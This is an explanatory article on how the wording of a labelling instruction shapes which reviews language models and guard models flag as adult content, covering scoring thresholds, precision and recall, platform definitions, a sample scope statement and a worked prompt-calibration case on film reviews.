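# Flagging adult content in reviews with language models: how the wording of the instruction decides what gets flagged

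## How a written instruction turns a language model into a review filter

Websites that publish reviews of films, restaurants or products often want to shield a general or young audience from adult content, meaning material the site considers unsuitable for those readers. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can sort the reviews once someone writes down in ordinary words what to look for. This text is the labelling instruction, or rule. Each rule has to specify whether adult content means only sex or also violence and strong language.

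An invented review of a heist film reads, "Slow first half hour, then a terrific robbery. The lead also spends most of the second act shirtless, and I have no complaints about that."

One site uses the instruction "Does this review describe sexual acts or nudity in explicit terms? Answer yes or no." For this review, the right answer is no. A site for schools uses "Flag any review with sexual content. Count innuendo, and count remarks on how attractive an actor's body is." Under that instruction, the right answer is yes. Both answers are correct because each follows its site's rule. A positive case is a review that should get a flag under a stated rule, so this review is a positive case only for the school site. *Case as Judge* (2026) makes the same point about moderation in general, that identical content can receive different labels under different requirements. A published experiment on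 film reviews similarly compared a one-line question with a detailed rule.

### From the instruction to a flag

The model receives the rule and the review as one piece of text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this input as a task instruction, a policy and the content, joined end to end. The model then estimates the probability that the content violates the policy.

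It may seem odd that a program which produces words can give a probability. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a small classifier of that name, has the clearest account of how it works. The prompt (the text that goes into the model) has a field for the general instruction, including how strict to be, a field for a yes/no question, and a field for the document. The model then computes a raw number for every word it could produce next. Shieldstral uses only the numbers for "yes" and "no". Call them y and n. The score is

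s = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

which always lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the gap between y and n. If y is 1 and n is 2, the score is about 0.27. The last step is a threshold, the score above which a review gets a flag. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so a review scoring 0.27 passes. A site that set the threshold at 0.25 would flag the same review without changing a word of its rule. Google's ShieldGemma works in the same way, again with a cut at 0.5, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026).

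Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a list of the broken rules by number and an explanation. If a model returns only a yes or no, there is no threshold to adjust, so rewording the rule becomes the main way to make the filter stricter or looser.

Some newer systems accept written rules as a language model does, but return only a choice, a probability or a score instead of generated text. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two of them, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. A confidence of 0.8 should mean that the system is right about 80% of the time. They found that Jev did not consistently meet this standard, though its confidence still helped identify doubtful cases for a person to check in several settings.

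### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose people apply the rule to 100 reviews and mark 16 as positive. The site scores the model against their answers, which are called the reference labels. The model flags 10 reviews, and 8 of those flags are right.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged reviews that are positive cases | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Recall | share of positive cases that the model flags | 8 of 16, or 50% |
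| False positive rate | share of the other reviews that the model flags anyway | 2 of 84, or 2.4% |
| Prevalence | share of all reviews that are positive cases | 16 of 100, or 16% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls. All four numbers also depend on which site's rule the reference labels follow. If the school site scored its filter against labels made for the first site, every correct flag on a shirtless remark would count as an error.

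The invented numbers are fairly close to an early real result. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities, one community at a time, and compared its decisions with those of the human moderators on 1,000 comments from each. Median precision was 83% and median recall about 40%, so the model was mostly right when it flagged a comment but missed more than half of what moderators had removed. It did best on the film community, r/movies, with 95% precision and 68% recall. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting finding is that a new model version can change what a filter flags even when the rule stays the same. With the same prompts and comments, median recall fell from 63% to 40% between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5.

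### Word lists and trained classifiers

The oldest automatic filters are lists of forbidden words. They are easy to run, but small changes in spelling get past them. They also don't account for meaning. A list that includes "naked" flags every review of *The Naked Gun*, and no sensible list would catch "I have no complaints about that".

Classifiers trained on labelled examples came next. People label thousands of texts according to written guidelines, and training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier is never given the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the labelled examples have in common.

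The review site Yelp (2024) has described how it trained a model to separate appropriate from inappropriate reviews. Moderators first scored past reviews for severity. Engineers then searched for similar reviews to enlarge the set, rebalanced the types of offence, and trained the model. The inappropriate class included "lewdness", which for the engineers covered sexual innuendo and pickup lines. An archived copy of Yelp's public guidelines doesn't define the word. If Yelp decided to tolerate innuendo, it would probably have to find those examples, relabel them and train the model again.

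Both methods use a language model. Yelp's classifier learns what to flag from labels, whereas the other method states the rule in the text that the model receives with each review.

While promoting a model that reads written rules, OpenAI conceded that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform it, and that its model takes more time and computing power. If a site has a settled definition of adult content and a large archive of past decisions, I would not assume that a prompt works better than a trained classifier.

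### The policy as the prompt

*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) describes the alternative of writing a policy document and giving it to the model along with the text to classify. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had both run safety or integrity teams at large technology companies, found the method brittle, slow and expensive at the time. Speed has since become less of a problem. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, Gemma 4, on posts from the social network Bluesky. The model processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy of some 3,000 words in the prompt, compared with 61 with only the short label definitions.

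The name for the method comes from a group at Spotify. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, set out what changes when the policy text does the work that labelled data used to do, and listed five challenges:

- **Converting the policy.** Human moderators fill gaps in a policy with shared understanding and discussion. A prompt has to carry all of that itself, and the only practical check is to compare the model's decisions with people's.
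- **Sensitivity to form.** Punctuation, layout and phrasing can change the output even when the meaning stays the same.
- **Technological determinism.** Platforms may drift towards rules that models handle easily and away from rules that suit their users.
- **Changing roles.** Policy writers need to understand how prompts behave, and engineers who edit prompts end up making policy.
- **Governance and accountability.** After a bad decision it is hard to tell whether the wording, the model's interpretation or some mixture of the two was at fault.

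Palla and colleagues tested the second of these on a dataset of 2,115 requests for music playlists, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning close to the original. A version with headings and bullet points did best, and a wordy one did worst. A version with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing were almost equally accurate (78.90% and 78.97%) but labeled some requests differently. So the texts that get flagged can change even when accuracy barely does. Adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, which suggests that the wordy version did worse because of padding more than detail.

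This approach is attractive because a site can change its filter by editing a sentence. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the edit itself is quick, but drafting and testing the rule take longer. They add that the site's rule is only one of several layers of instructions, and that the model developer's instructions take priority over it.

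### Built-in categories and supplied rules

A site can give its rule to a general-purpose model or to a guard model, a language model trained to classify content as allowed or not. Some guard models come with definitions of what is unsafe. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls these "prebaked" and gives Meta's Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as examples. Others, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take whatever rule the user supplies.

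The line is blurrier than that. *Policy Over Purpose* describes ShieldGemma as scoring content against a policy definition written in plain language, and Llama Guard also takes its list of categories as part of the prompt. Having a place to put the rule is one thing, and training that makes the model responsive to a new rule is another. Majumdar and colleagues measured the gap on 1,000 random Bluesky posts:

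| Model and rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, its own categories | 9% | 42% |
| Llama Guard, Bluesky's policy | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 4 (general-purpose), Bluesky's policy | 30% | 83% |

Llama Guard did slightly better when given the policy, but the general-purpose model it derives from did much better than Llama Guard with the same policy. People judged only 2.7% of these posts unsafe, so the recall figures are rough estimates based on fewer than thirty posts. The general-purpose model also did better on the study's other sets of posts.

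Developers who want a guard model to respond to new rules train it on examples where the correct answer depends on the rule. Shieldstral's training data pairs the same violent text with a question about violence, where the correct answer is yes, and a question about some other harm, where it is no. A model that has only learned to spot unsafe-looking text gets the second question wrong. *CoPE* (2025) describes a related method, "Contradictory Example Training", meant to teach a small model to interpret policies instead of memorising them.

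Some models combine built-in categories with the operator's own instructions. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with more than 80 built-in types of risk, which the operator can narrow, widen or replace at the time of use. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) has its own categories and also accepts a custom policy.

A model given a written rule may still apply a different definition of adult content. In the Bluesky test, Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts, more than ten times the share that people judged unsafe.

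### What is particular to reviews

Most of this evidence comes from social media posts. Reviews tend to be longer, often a paragraph or more, but they are still short enough that a single ambiguous remark can decide the label. They also differ from posts in that they describe somebody else's work. A review of an erotic thriller can hardly avoid mentioning that the film is erotic, and a parent's warning about a long nude scene is useful to the audience the filter protects. Reviewers also quote, and may repeat a lewd line of dialogue because they disliked it. A rule that mentions only "sexual content" leaves unclear whether the model should flag description and quotation.

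Adult material is also rare in reviews. Yelp received about 22 million reviews worldwide in 2025 and removed about 46,200 in the United States for inappropriate content of all kinds, including threats and hate speech. The two figures cover different territories, so they don't give an exact rate, but it is probably well below 1%.

A filter's precision falls when positive cases are rare. If the filter from the small example, with its recall of 50% and false positive rate of 2 in 84, runs on 10,000 reviews of which 100 are positive cases, it finds 50 of them. It also flags about 236 of the 9,900 harmless reviews, so precision drops from 80% to about 17% with the same model and rule. Yelp's engineers faced this problem after their classifier had done well on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews. Before releasing it, they simulated traffic with different shares of inappropriate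 reviews and used the results to choose a threshold. Yelp's moderators still check the flagged reviews by hand.

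## Deciding what the label should cover

A site has to decide which reviews it wants to catch before anyone writes a rule for the model, and existing rules are of limited help. Yelp's *Content Guidelines* allow "colorful language" but not lewdness. The definition that Yelp's engineers used for their classifier covers innuendo, pickup lines, sexual harassment, and solicitation of sexual favors. All of these except innuendo are directed at another person. That suits a site where people review restaurants and plumbers, but on a film site only innuendo is likely to come up often.

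Common Sense Media runs a review site for families, and under its *Community guidelines* staff remove any post "that we feel is obscene" or objectionable. This can work when the people who wrote the rule also apply it, but a model given the same sentence has to make up its own definitions of "obscene" and "objectionable".

Five choices supply most of that definition. Each one below comes with a pair of invented reviews that it can separate.

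### What the filter is for

> "There's full nudity about an hour in, so watch it yourself before your ten-year-old does."

> "The waiter was gorgeous and I told him so all evening. Ask for Marco."

A site that moderates for civility would flag the second review, because it sexualises a named man, Marco, at his workplace. The first review is harmless by that standard. A search filter meant to keep any mention of nudity away from children would flag the first review and might well let the second through. Google's *Prohibited & restricted content*, which sets the rules for Google Maps, lists "unwanted sexualization or objectification of a person" under harassment, separately from its two headings on sexual material.

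Amazon holds advertisements to a stricter standard than customer reviews. Its *Community Guidelines* let customers discuss sex products, and books and films with sexual content, as long as they avoid profanity, obscene language, nudity and "sexually explicit images or descriptions". The rule doesn't mention innuendo. Amazon Ads' *Prohibited Content* rules out "suggestive language or double entendres", as well as swear words disguised with symbols. A joke about how much action a mattress has seen would probably be allowed in a customer's review but not in an advertisement. The difference is sensible, because people see advertisements without asking to and brands are responsible for the ones they run.

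Protecting children doesn't have to mean banning innuendo either. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) sets age ratings for films in the UK. A film it rates PG should not generally unsettle a child of about eight. Its *Guide to Sex* allows PG films to allude to stronger material, such as through innuendo, in a way that younger viewers are unlikely to understand. The musical *In the Heights* got a PG although its characters sing about who slept with whom and whether a handsome cab company employee has a "big taxi". The BBFC found the jokes comic rather than crude, and noted that the fast lyrics rarely dwell on them.

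Yelp treats innuendo as lewdness, while the BBFC accepts it in films for children. Both positions make sense, because a child who misses the joke takes little from it, but a waiter who is its target understands it. The school site in the earlier example flags all innuendo, which is stricter than the BBFC's standard for eight-year-olds. The school may have good reasons for this, such as older pupils who would get the jokes, but it needs to identify those reasons before it can settle borderline cases.

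### Sex only, or also violence and swearing

> "Two people lose their heads in the first ten minutes, and the camera lingers on the stumps."

> "The two leads spend most of the film in bed, and not to sleep."

"Adult content" could cover both profanity and sexual content, or only sexual content. Google Maps has separate headings for sexual material, for violence and gore, and for obscenity and profanity. Amazon also has a heading for profanity, but it repeats the profanity ban in its paragraph about sexual content, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

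Swearing is hard to classify because many swear words are sexual in origin but rarely in use. "The villain is a magnificent son of a bitch" contains no sexual content in any ordinary sense. Yet under the guidelines that the BBFC announced in *Our new Classification Guidelines are here* (2024), "son of a bitch" takes a film to at least a 12A or 12 rating "regardless of context", as do other terms with misogynistic or sexualised connotations. The BBFC treats this as a matter of language, separate from sex, but a site that uses a single label for everything can't make that distinction. If its readers later complain that it hides too many reviews with swearing, it can't relax its treatment of swearing without rechecking every flagged review to find out why it was flagged.

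### The review, or the film it describes

> (Of an erotic drama with an 18 certificate) "Beautifully shot, and her best score in years."

> (Of a baking documentary) "I came for the sourdough and stayed for the baker's forearms. He can knead me any day."

A filter that judges the text flags the second review, while one that judges the film flags the first. Amazon chose to judge the text, and its guidelines for reviewers don't apply to the content of the products, "for example, content of a book". The Parents Guide on IMDb is about the films. Users vote on how severe a title is in each of five categories (sex and nudity, violence and gore, profanity, drink and drugs, frightening scenes) and describe the relevant scenes. These descriptions are meant to help parents, but a filter that judged only their text would probably flag many of them.

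Yelp has different rules for text and photos. It doesn't want photos of nudity, near nudity or suggestive acts even when they are "an accurate representation of the business's services or products". Its rule for text has no matching clause, so a truthful sentence about topless dancers at a club is a borderline case, although a truthful photo of them would clearly break the photo rule.

If a site wants to know whether the film itself contains adult content, a language model that sees only the review is a poor way to find out. The review of the erotic drama, for example, contains no evidence either way. Looking up the film's age rating would be cheaper and more accurate.

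### Explicit only, or also suggestive

> "The sex scene is long and shows everything."

> "This sofa has ruined me for other sofas. We're taking things slowly, but it has met my parents."

Explicit content directly names or describes sexual acts or body parts, while suggestive content leaves the reader to infer the sexual meaning. The sofa review is a very mild example of suggestive content. Google Maps could still remove it, because its rules against "adult-themed content" cover "any content that sexualizes inanimate objects". Amazon's rule on sexual content would not cover it.

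Google's version of the same heading covers non-explicit pornography and anything "intended to be sexually gratifying". The glossary entry in Google's *Adult-themed content* gives a general definition, "non-explicit sexual content or other adult content", which is partly circular. An older one-line rule from Google for shopping reviews bars only material that is "sexually explicit or contains profanity". A model given the shopping rule would have no reason to flag the sofa, while one given the Maps rule would at least have to consider it. Whether models can recognise innuendo is a separate question.

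### Description and quotation, or only the reviewer's own remarks

> "The captain's line about inspecting her rigging got a groan from the whole cinema."

> "The captain can inspect my rigging whenever he likes."

The first reviewer quotes a lewd joke and dislikes it, while the second makes one. If the aim is civility, only the second review should be flagged. If the aim is to control which words a child reads, both probably should be, since the child would still read the quoted words.

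eBay has a narrow exception for quotation. A reviewer may repeat a profane word from a product's title, for instance the title of a CD, but "only in the context of the title". Google has a broader one for sexual material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, if it relates to the place under review and readers get enough information to understand the context.

Google Maps removes profanity used to offend other users or "emphasize criticism" but allows inoffensive uses. Taken literally, this rule treats a diner who swears in disgust at a burger differently from one who swears in delight. A site that copied the clause into a prompt could end up with a filter that hides more negative reviews than positive ones. That would be a serious fault in a review site, and an overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal it.

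The amount of text each label covers also matters. Google generally removes a whole post even if only one part of it breaks the rules, so a single quoted line can lead to the removal of five paragraphs about the cinematography. A site could hide only that sentence, but it would then need to label individual sentences.

### What US law leaves to the site

The *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* bars U.S. businesses from using standard contract terms that forbid or punish customers' reviews. The Act preserves their right to remove certain content from their own websites, including anything "libelous, harassing, abusive, obscene, vulgar, sexually explicit", or inappropriate with respect to race, gender, sexuality and similar characteristics. They may also remove content that is unrelated to their goods or services, or clearly false or misleading.

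The Act defines "form contract" and "pictorial", but none of the words that matter for an adult-content label. The FTC, the federal agency that enforces the Act together with state attorneys general, repeats the list in its guidance for businesses without defining the words either. Since "obscene", "vulgar" and "sexually explicit" are listed separately, they presumably mean different things, but the text gives no way to tell them apart. Violence is not on the list, so a shop that banned gory reviews in its terms of sale would have to argue that gore is "vulgar" or find some other ground.

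The law mainly covers what customers write about a business they deal with, so most of it probably doesn't apply to a site where people review other companies' films. The list sets out what a shop may remove, but it's too vague to serve as a labelling instruction.

### How guard models define the category

A site that uses a guard model or moderation service with its default definitions also accepts the way those definitions settle the choices above. OpenAI's free moderation service has fixed categories. Its sexual category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement, such as the description of sexual activity", and the promotion of sexual services, but excludes sex education and wellness. The default wording for Llama Guard 4, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, covers "depictions of nude adults" and "erotic descriptions or explicit depictions of sex acts". The definition in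 Google's *ShieldGemma model card* covers "references to sexual acts or other lewd content", with an exception for medical and scientific terms about anatomy or sex education.

The review comment "The sex scene in the middle is clumsy and goes on too long" fits Google's definition because it refers to a sexual act. It falls outside OpenAI's because it isn't meant to arouse, and outside Meta's because it is neither erotic nor explicit. These judgments come from reading the definitions, and the models may behave differently.

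| Choice | OpenAI's moderation service | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence on screen | Separate category | No category for depictions, only for encouraging or excusing violent crime | No category for depictions, only for dangerous content such as instructions for harm |
| Swearing | No category | No category | No category |
| Review or film | The text | The text | The text |
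| Suggestive remarks | Only if meant to arouse | Unclear, since the wording names only erotic and explicit material | Depends on the meaning of "lewd" |
| Quotation | Open | Open | Open |

Yelp's engineers counted innuendo as lewd, while Google's examples are "sexually graphic descriptions" and content meant to arouse. A site that sends reviews to ShieldGemma with the standard text can't know in advance which of these standards the model will apply.

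Definitions also vary for the same model or model family. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 defines the sexual category as "Responses that contain erotica", which leaves out nudity. For ShieldGemma 2, a later model that checks images, Google narrowed the category to "explicit or graphic sexual acts".

The developers wrote these definitions to moderate chatbots. Meta's definition covers what "AI models should not create", so it is a poor fit for a film review written by a person. Operators can substitute their own descriptions, but Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the rule and may behave unpredictably when a case is ambiguous or nuanced, as most of the cases above are.

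Mistral AI, which developed Shieldstral, lets the operator decide what the label should cover because it argues that definitions of safety differ between applications and no single set of categories is "correct". This seems right, but it also means the default won't help a site whose question is vague.

### Why a yes or no hides a scale

Film classifiers have worked with graded wording for a long time. The BBFC's current terms for sex are:

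| Age rating | Sex references | Sexual activity |
|---|---|---|
| U (all ages) | "very mild" | "very mild", for example kissing |
| PG (general viewing, with parental guidance) | "mild sex references and innuendo only" | Implied, discreet and infrequent |
| 12A/12 | "moderate"; frequent crude references unlikely to be acceptable | Brief and discreet |
| 15 | "strong"; frequent crude references unlikely to be acceptable | Usually without graphic detail |
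| 18 | No stated limit | Adults choose for themselves, with exceptions mainly for risk of harm |

A yes/no label splits this scale at one point and loses the finer levels. Suppose a site has 1,000 reviews, of which 30 have mild sexual content, 15 moderate and 5 strong. If staff record only whether the content is strong, they label 5 reviews yes and 995 no. If the site later opens a section for schools and needs to flag mild and moderate content too, someone has to reread all 995. If staff had recorded the level, the site could flag all 50 reviews by lowering the threshold.

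A model's score usually doesn't measure how explicit a review is. OpenAI describes its scores, which run from 0 to 1, as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Under a rule about nudity, a plain mention of one brief nude scene could score high because the nudity is clear, while an elaborate filthy joke could score low because the model's interpretation of it is uncertain. Raising the threshold would then unflag the joke before the nude scene. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, and warns that policies that rely on them may need recalibrating.

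Yelp had severity scores from its moderators, but it trained its classifier on only two classes, the most egregious reviews and those that complied with the guidelines. That is reasonable for deciding what to keep off the site altogether, since a single action needs only one threshold. But the training data probably included few mild cases, so the classifier's output would be unreliable for a stricter filter.

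Levels are worth the extra work when a site has more than one audience or expects to change its threshold for flagging. Public opinion about sexual content does change. After consulting 12,000 people in 2023, the BBFC became stricter about sex scenes at the border between 12A/12 and 15, particularly prolonged or detailed ones, and more lenient about some sex references at 15. A site that used one yes/no label for both scenes and references would have had trouble following that change.

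Separate labels help when different kinds of content call for different treatment, such as a click-through warning for gore and review by a moderator for remarks about the waiter. IMDb's Parents Guide combines the two approaches by rating each of five categories as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also keeps the number of votes for each level, which distinguishes a title that users split between mild and severe from one that everyone calls moderate.

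Adding levels also adds boundaries that people can disagree about. In the BBFC's table, the wording on references at 12A/12 and at 15 differs only in "moderate" and "strong", and no one could apply those two words consistently without examples. The BBFC provides examples in its case studies of films. *Mean Girls* (2024) is a 12A because its sexual humour lacks strong or crude detail. *Paris, 13th District* is an 18, even though the strongest detail isn't shown, because the sex scenes are frequent and sex is such a large part of what the film is about. A site that borrows the adjectives should write its own case studies, since none of the BBFC's are about reviews.

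The strength of sexual content is also different from its explicitness. If a site defines its levels as none, suggestive and explicit, a parent's mild warning that "It has one short sex scene" will rank above a long innuendo about a trombone, even if the innuendo is very strong, because the warning mentions sex directly.

### A scope statement for an imagined site

Back Row is an invented film-review site with a general readership and a separate view for children under 13. The statement below defines the labels for the site's staff, and whoever writes the model's labelling instruction works from it.

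> Back Row's sexual-content label decides which reviews the under-13 view hides, not which reviews the site deletes. Judge only the title and body of the review, and ignore anything you know about the film. The label covers sex and nudity. Violence and swearing have their own labels, and a swear word counts here only if the writer uses it in its sexual sense. Level 0 (none) covers romance, kissing, or a mention of the film's certificate ("Rated 18, and it earns it"). Level 1 (mild) covers a passing mention of sex or nudity ("There's full nudity about an hour in"), a light innuendo, or a remark about looks ("He spends the second act shirtless, and I have no complaints"). Level 2 (moderate) covers a crude joke, a sexual wish about an actor or character ("The captain can inspect my rigging whenever he likes"), or an account of a sex scene that goes beyond saying that it's there. Level 3 (strong)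 covers detail about sexual acts or genitals, whether in plain words or in code, and anything written to arouse. The under-13 view hides levels 2 and 3, and other readers see level 3 after a click. Give a quoted or reported line the level it would have as the reviewer's own remark, because a child reads the same words either way. A review that quotes the line about the captain to complain about it is therefore also level 2. Plain terms for the body, birth or sex education are never above level 1. The strongest passage sets the level for the whole review, and several mild passages don't add up to a moderate one. If two levels fit equally well, choose the higher one and mark the review as borderline. Send any remark that harasses a real person to a moderator, whatever its level. The editor rereads this statement every December, along with that year's borderline reviews.

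## A worked case: one question and one detailed rule for film reviews

Some sites, like Back Row, have a scope statement that sets out what they want, but many people who set up a filter have only a short question and a sense that some of the answers are wrong. *Intent-based Prompt Calibration* (Levi, Brosh and Friedmann, 2024) describes a program for that situation. It starts from a short instruction, collects labelled examples, and rewrites the instruction until a model's answers match the labels. One of the test tasks was finding adult content in film reviews, which the paper calls parental guidance. The models used, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, are long out of date, but the first and last instructions from the test still show how much a definition can change between a question and a rule.

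The program started with the question "Does this movie contain ah [sic] adult content? answer Yes or No". The target was a rule of about 150 words that represented a user with particular tastes. GPT-4 Turbo applied that rule to reviews, and its answers became the reference labels. The program had to use these labels to bring the question closer to the rule.

### The long rule, clause by clause

Each invented review below is a positive case because of one clause only, as long as one reads the clauses narrowly.

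| Wording in the rule | Invented review |
|---|---|
| "explicit descriptions of sex" | "They have sex on the kitchen table, and we get all of it." |
| "violence" | "He saws through the guard's wrist, and we see every stroke." |
| "strong language" | "The bride's father calls the vicar a bastard eleven times." |
| "suggestive dialogue" | "What those two say to each other in the lift is pretty suggestive." |
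| "nuanced portrayals of relationships" | "A finely shaded portrait of two sisters who run a bakery and haven't spoken since the funeral." |
| "indirect references to sex or desire" | "By the second week she's finding reasons to walk past the forge." |
| "adult humour and jokes" told in a light-hearted way | "Grandad takes the hash brownies to the church fete. Daft and lovely." |
| "implicit adult content conveyed through cinematic techniques or complex narratives" | "The cellar door shuts, the music stops, and only the dog comes back up." |
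| "restrained portrayals of infidelity or taboo relationships" | "The husband's affair is over before the film starts, and nobody raises their voice about it." |
| "personal remarks on the attractiveness of actors" | "The plot makes no sense, but the man playing the inspector is ridiculously handsome." |
| "suggestive comments that reviewers make" | "I watched the rowing scenes twice, and not for the rowing." |

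The examples use brownies and a cellar because a sexual joke, or a tactful cut away from a bedroom, would already count as an indirect reference to sex. For sexual material, the clauses on humour and cinematic technique mostly repeat an earlier one, and they add new cases only for subjects such as drugs or murder. The humour clause's closing words, "ensuring they are not missed", add no cases, but they might make a model more inclined to answer yes.

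The two sisters get a flag only under a literal reading of the rule. Levi and colleagues presumably meant sexual relationships, since the other two items in the list are about sex, but the clause doesn't include the word "sexual". Reviewers like to praise films for nuanced relationships, so a model that applied the clause literally would hide many reviews of quiet family dramas.

"Strong language" has a smaller problem. Read literally, the rule covers explicit *descriptions* of strong language, such as a review's report of the father's swearing, but not the reviewer's own swearing, as in "a bloody awful film". Most people would want the same answer for both, but the model has to infer that.

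The last two clauses are about the reviewer's behaviour, while most of the others are about what happens in the film. They're also the hardest to guess from the phrase "adult content". Back Row puts a remark about looks at its mild level and shows it to children under 13. An arbitrary preference like this is a fair test for a program that is supposed to discover what a user wants, because the program can't work it out by common sense.

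### Faults in the two texts

The short question is about the film, while the long rule is about the review. A model can often answer the question without the review, because its training text covers most well-known films. Levi and colleagues started their other two tasks, on spoilers and sentiment, with questions that begin "Does this movie review", so the wording here was probably a slip. It still affects the comparison, because changing only "movie" to "movie review" might raise the score, and that gain would have nothing to do with innuendo or jokes.

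The long rule also defines "no" only by what a review lacks. Its last sentence gives a no to reviews without explicit content, "significant implications of mature themes" or the subtleties already listed. The spoiler rule in the same study is better in this respect because it describes three kinds of review that should get a no, including praise or criticism of acting and pacing that doesn't depend on the plot.

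A catch-all category can work if the other category is clearly defined. The study's sentiment rule assigns "no" only to reviews that explicitly express dissatisfaction and "yes" to all others, which most people could apply. The positive category in the adult-content rule is open-ended, so the model has to classify "Not a bare shoulder in it, thank God" without clear guidance.

The rule's worst fault is that its two halves conflict, so two careful readers could defend opposite answers from the text. For example, the review "You can guess what the lodger grows in the loft" hints slightly at drugs. It gets a yes under the first half because it fits "subtle adult themes", and the examples after "such as" aren't a complete list. It gets a no under the last sentence because nothing in it is explicit, the implication is hardly significant, and drugs aren't among the subtleties mentioned.

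The rule opens with "Augment the IMDB review classifier", an instruction to someone improving a classifier, and the spoiler rule opens similarly. Levi and colleagues write that they composed these reference prompts, but the phrases look like leftovers from a program that rewrites prompts. This is a guess from the style, but if it's right, the target may resemble the text their own program tends to produce, which would make it easier to match.

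### How the program rewrites an instruction

The "calibration" in the title means fitting the wording to what the user intends, not making a model's confidence accurate.

1. The user supplies a first instruction, a short description of the task and, optionally, a few examples.
2. A language model invents difficult reviews. In the first round its prompt calls for reviews that the current instruction will get wrong, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. In later rounds it also receives earlier failures, and some real reviews whose style and length it should copy.
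3. A person, or another model, labels the invented reviews.
4. The model under test labels the same reviews using the current instruction, and the program counts each kind of error.
5. A model with a separate prompt, the analyser, groups the errors and summarises them in fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).
6. A model writes a new instruction from that summary and from the last few instructions with their scores.
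7. The program repeats steps 2 to 6 until the score stops improving or it reaches a set limit.

Suppose the first instruction is the one-line question and step 2 produces "For two years he tells his wife it's choir practice." An annotator with the long rule in mind labels it yes, and the model answers no. The analyser reports that the instruction misses implied affairs, and the next version includes them. The next batch might include a sentence about a man who lies to his wife about gambling, to test whether the new clause also covers lies that aren't about affairs.

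Most real reviews are negative cases under the long rule, so a random batch of 50 would contain few positive cases and even fewer near the boundary. Inventing reviews avoids this problem. The synthetic reviews in the study were split almost evenly between positive and negative cases.

The program treats the labels as always right. The analyser prompt that Levi and colleagues print for rating tasks describes them as "absolutely correct", and the model that writes the new instruction has to follow the error analysis even if "it seems there is a contradiction between these instructions, and the task". This makes sense if the labels are the only record of what the user wants, but it also means that an annotator's mistake can become part of the rule.

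Labelling mistakes are common enough to matter. Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, found 162 test items, 4.6% of their test data, on which three different optimisers gave the same answer in every run, but an answer that differed from the label. When they read these items, they found that most of the labels were clearly wrong.

Levi and colleagues released their code under the name AutoPrompt. The project page, *AutoPrompt*, recommends starting with a human annotator, with a model as the alternative. It puts the usual cost with GPT-4 Turbo at under a dollar and the time at a few minutes. It also gives an example of how sensitive models were to phrasing. Two instructions for spotting spoilers, one about "significant plot revelations or critical points" and the other about "essential revelations or critical details", scored 81 and 72 on the same benchmark, though few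 readers would say they define spoilers differently. Some of any optimiser's gains may therefore come from lucky phrasing rather than a clearer definition.

### The test and its results

The reviews came from the IMDB review dataset, a standard research collection that leaves out reviews with middling ratings. Levi and colleagues compared their program with OPRO and PE, two earlier optimisers that also use a language model to rewrite instructions. OPRO proposes new instructions based on earlier ones and their scores, and PE uses a different prompt for the rewriting. Both learned from real IMDB reviews, while the new program started with 10 real reviews and generated the rest. Each method ran for 50 iterations.

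The test set for each task had 250 positive and 250 negative reviews, so a filter that always answered no would score 50%. On a live site, where positive cases are rare, the same filter would score very high while flagging nothing. The even split avoids this problem, but its results give little information about precision in real use.

Levi and colleagues report accuracy for adult content only in a chart. In that chart, the new program scored higher than both rivals and its results varied less. They don't print the program's final instruction for this task, so a reader can't check whether the program ever produced the clause about actors' looks.

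The paper does print the results for spoilers. OPRO's best instruction mostly rephrased the original question, but referred to a synopsis instead of a review: "Examine the movie synopsis with vigilance for spoiler content". PE's instruction covered part of the hidden rule. The new program's instruction listed reasons for yes and reasons for no, both close to those in the hidden rule, including the point that veiled hints count. It also included unnecessary wording about ensuring "a genuine viewing experience for others".

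The tests of the program's separate parts cover spoilers only, with 50 training examples:

| Version of the program | Accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4% | 72.6% |
| No new reviews invented between rounds | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| No synthetic reviews | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| No error analysis | 77.8% | 64.3% |

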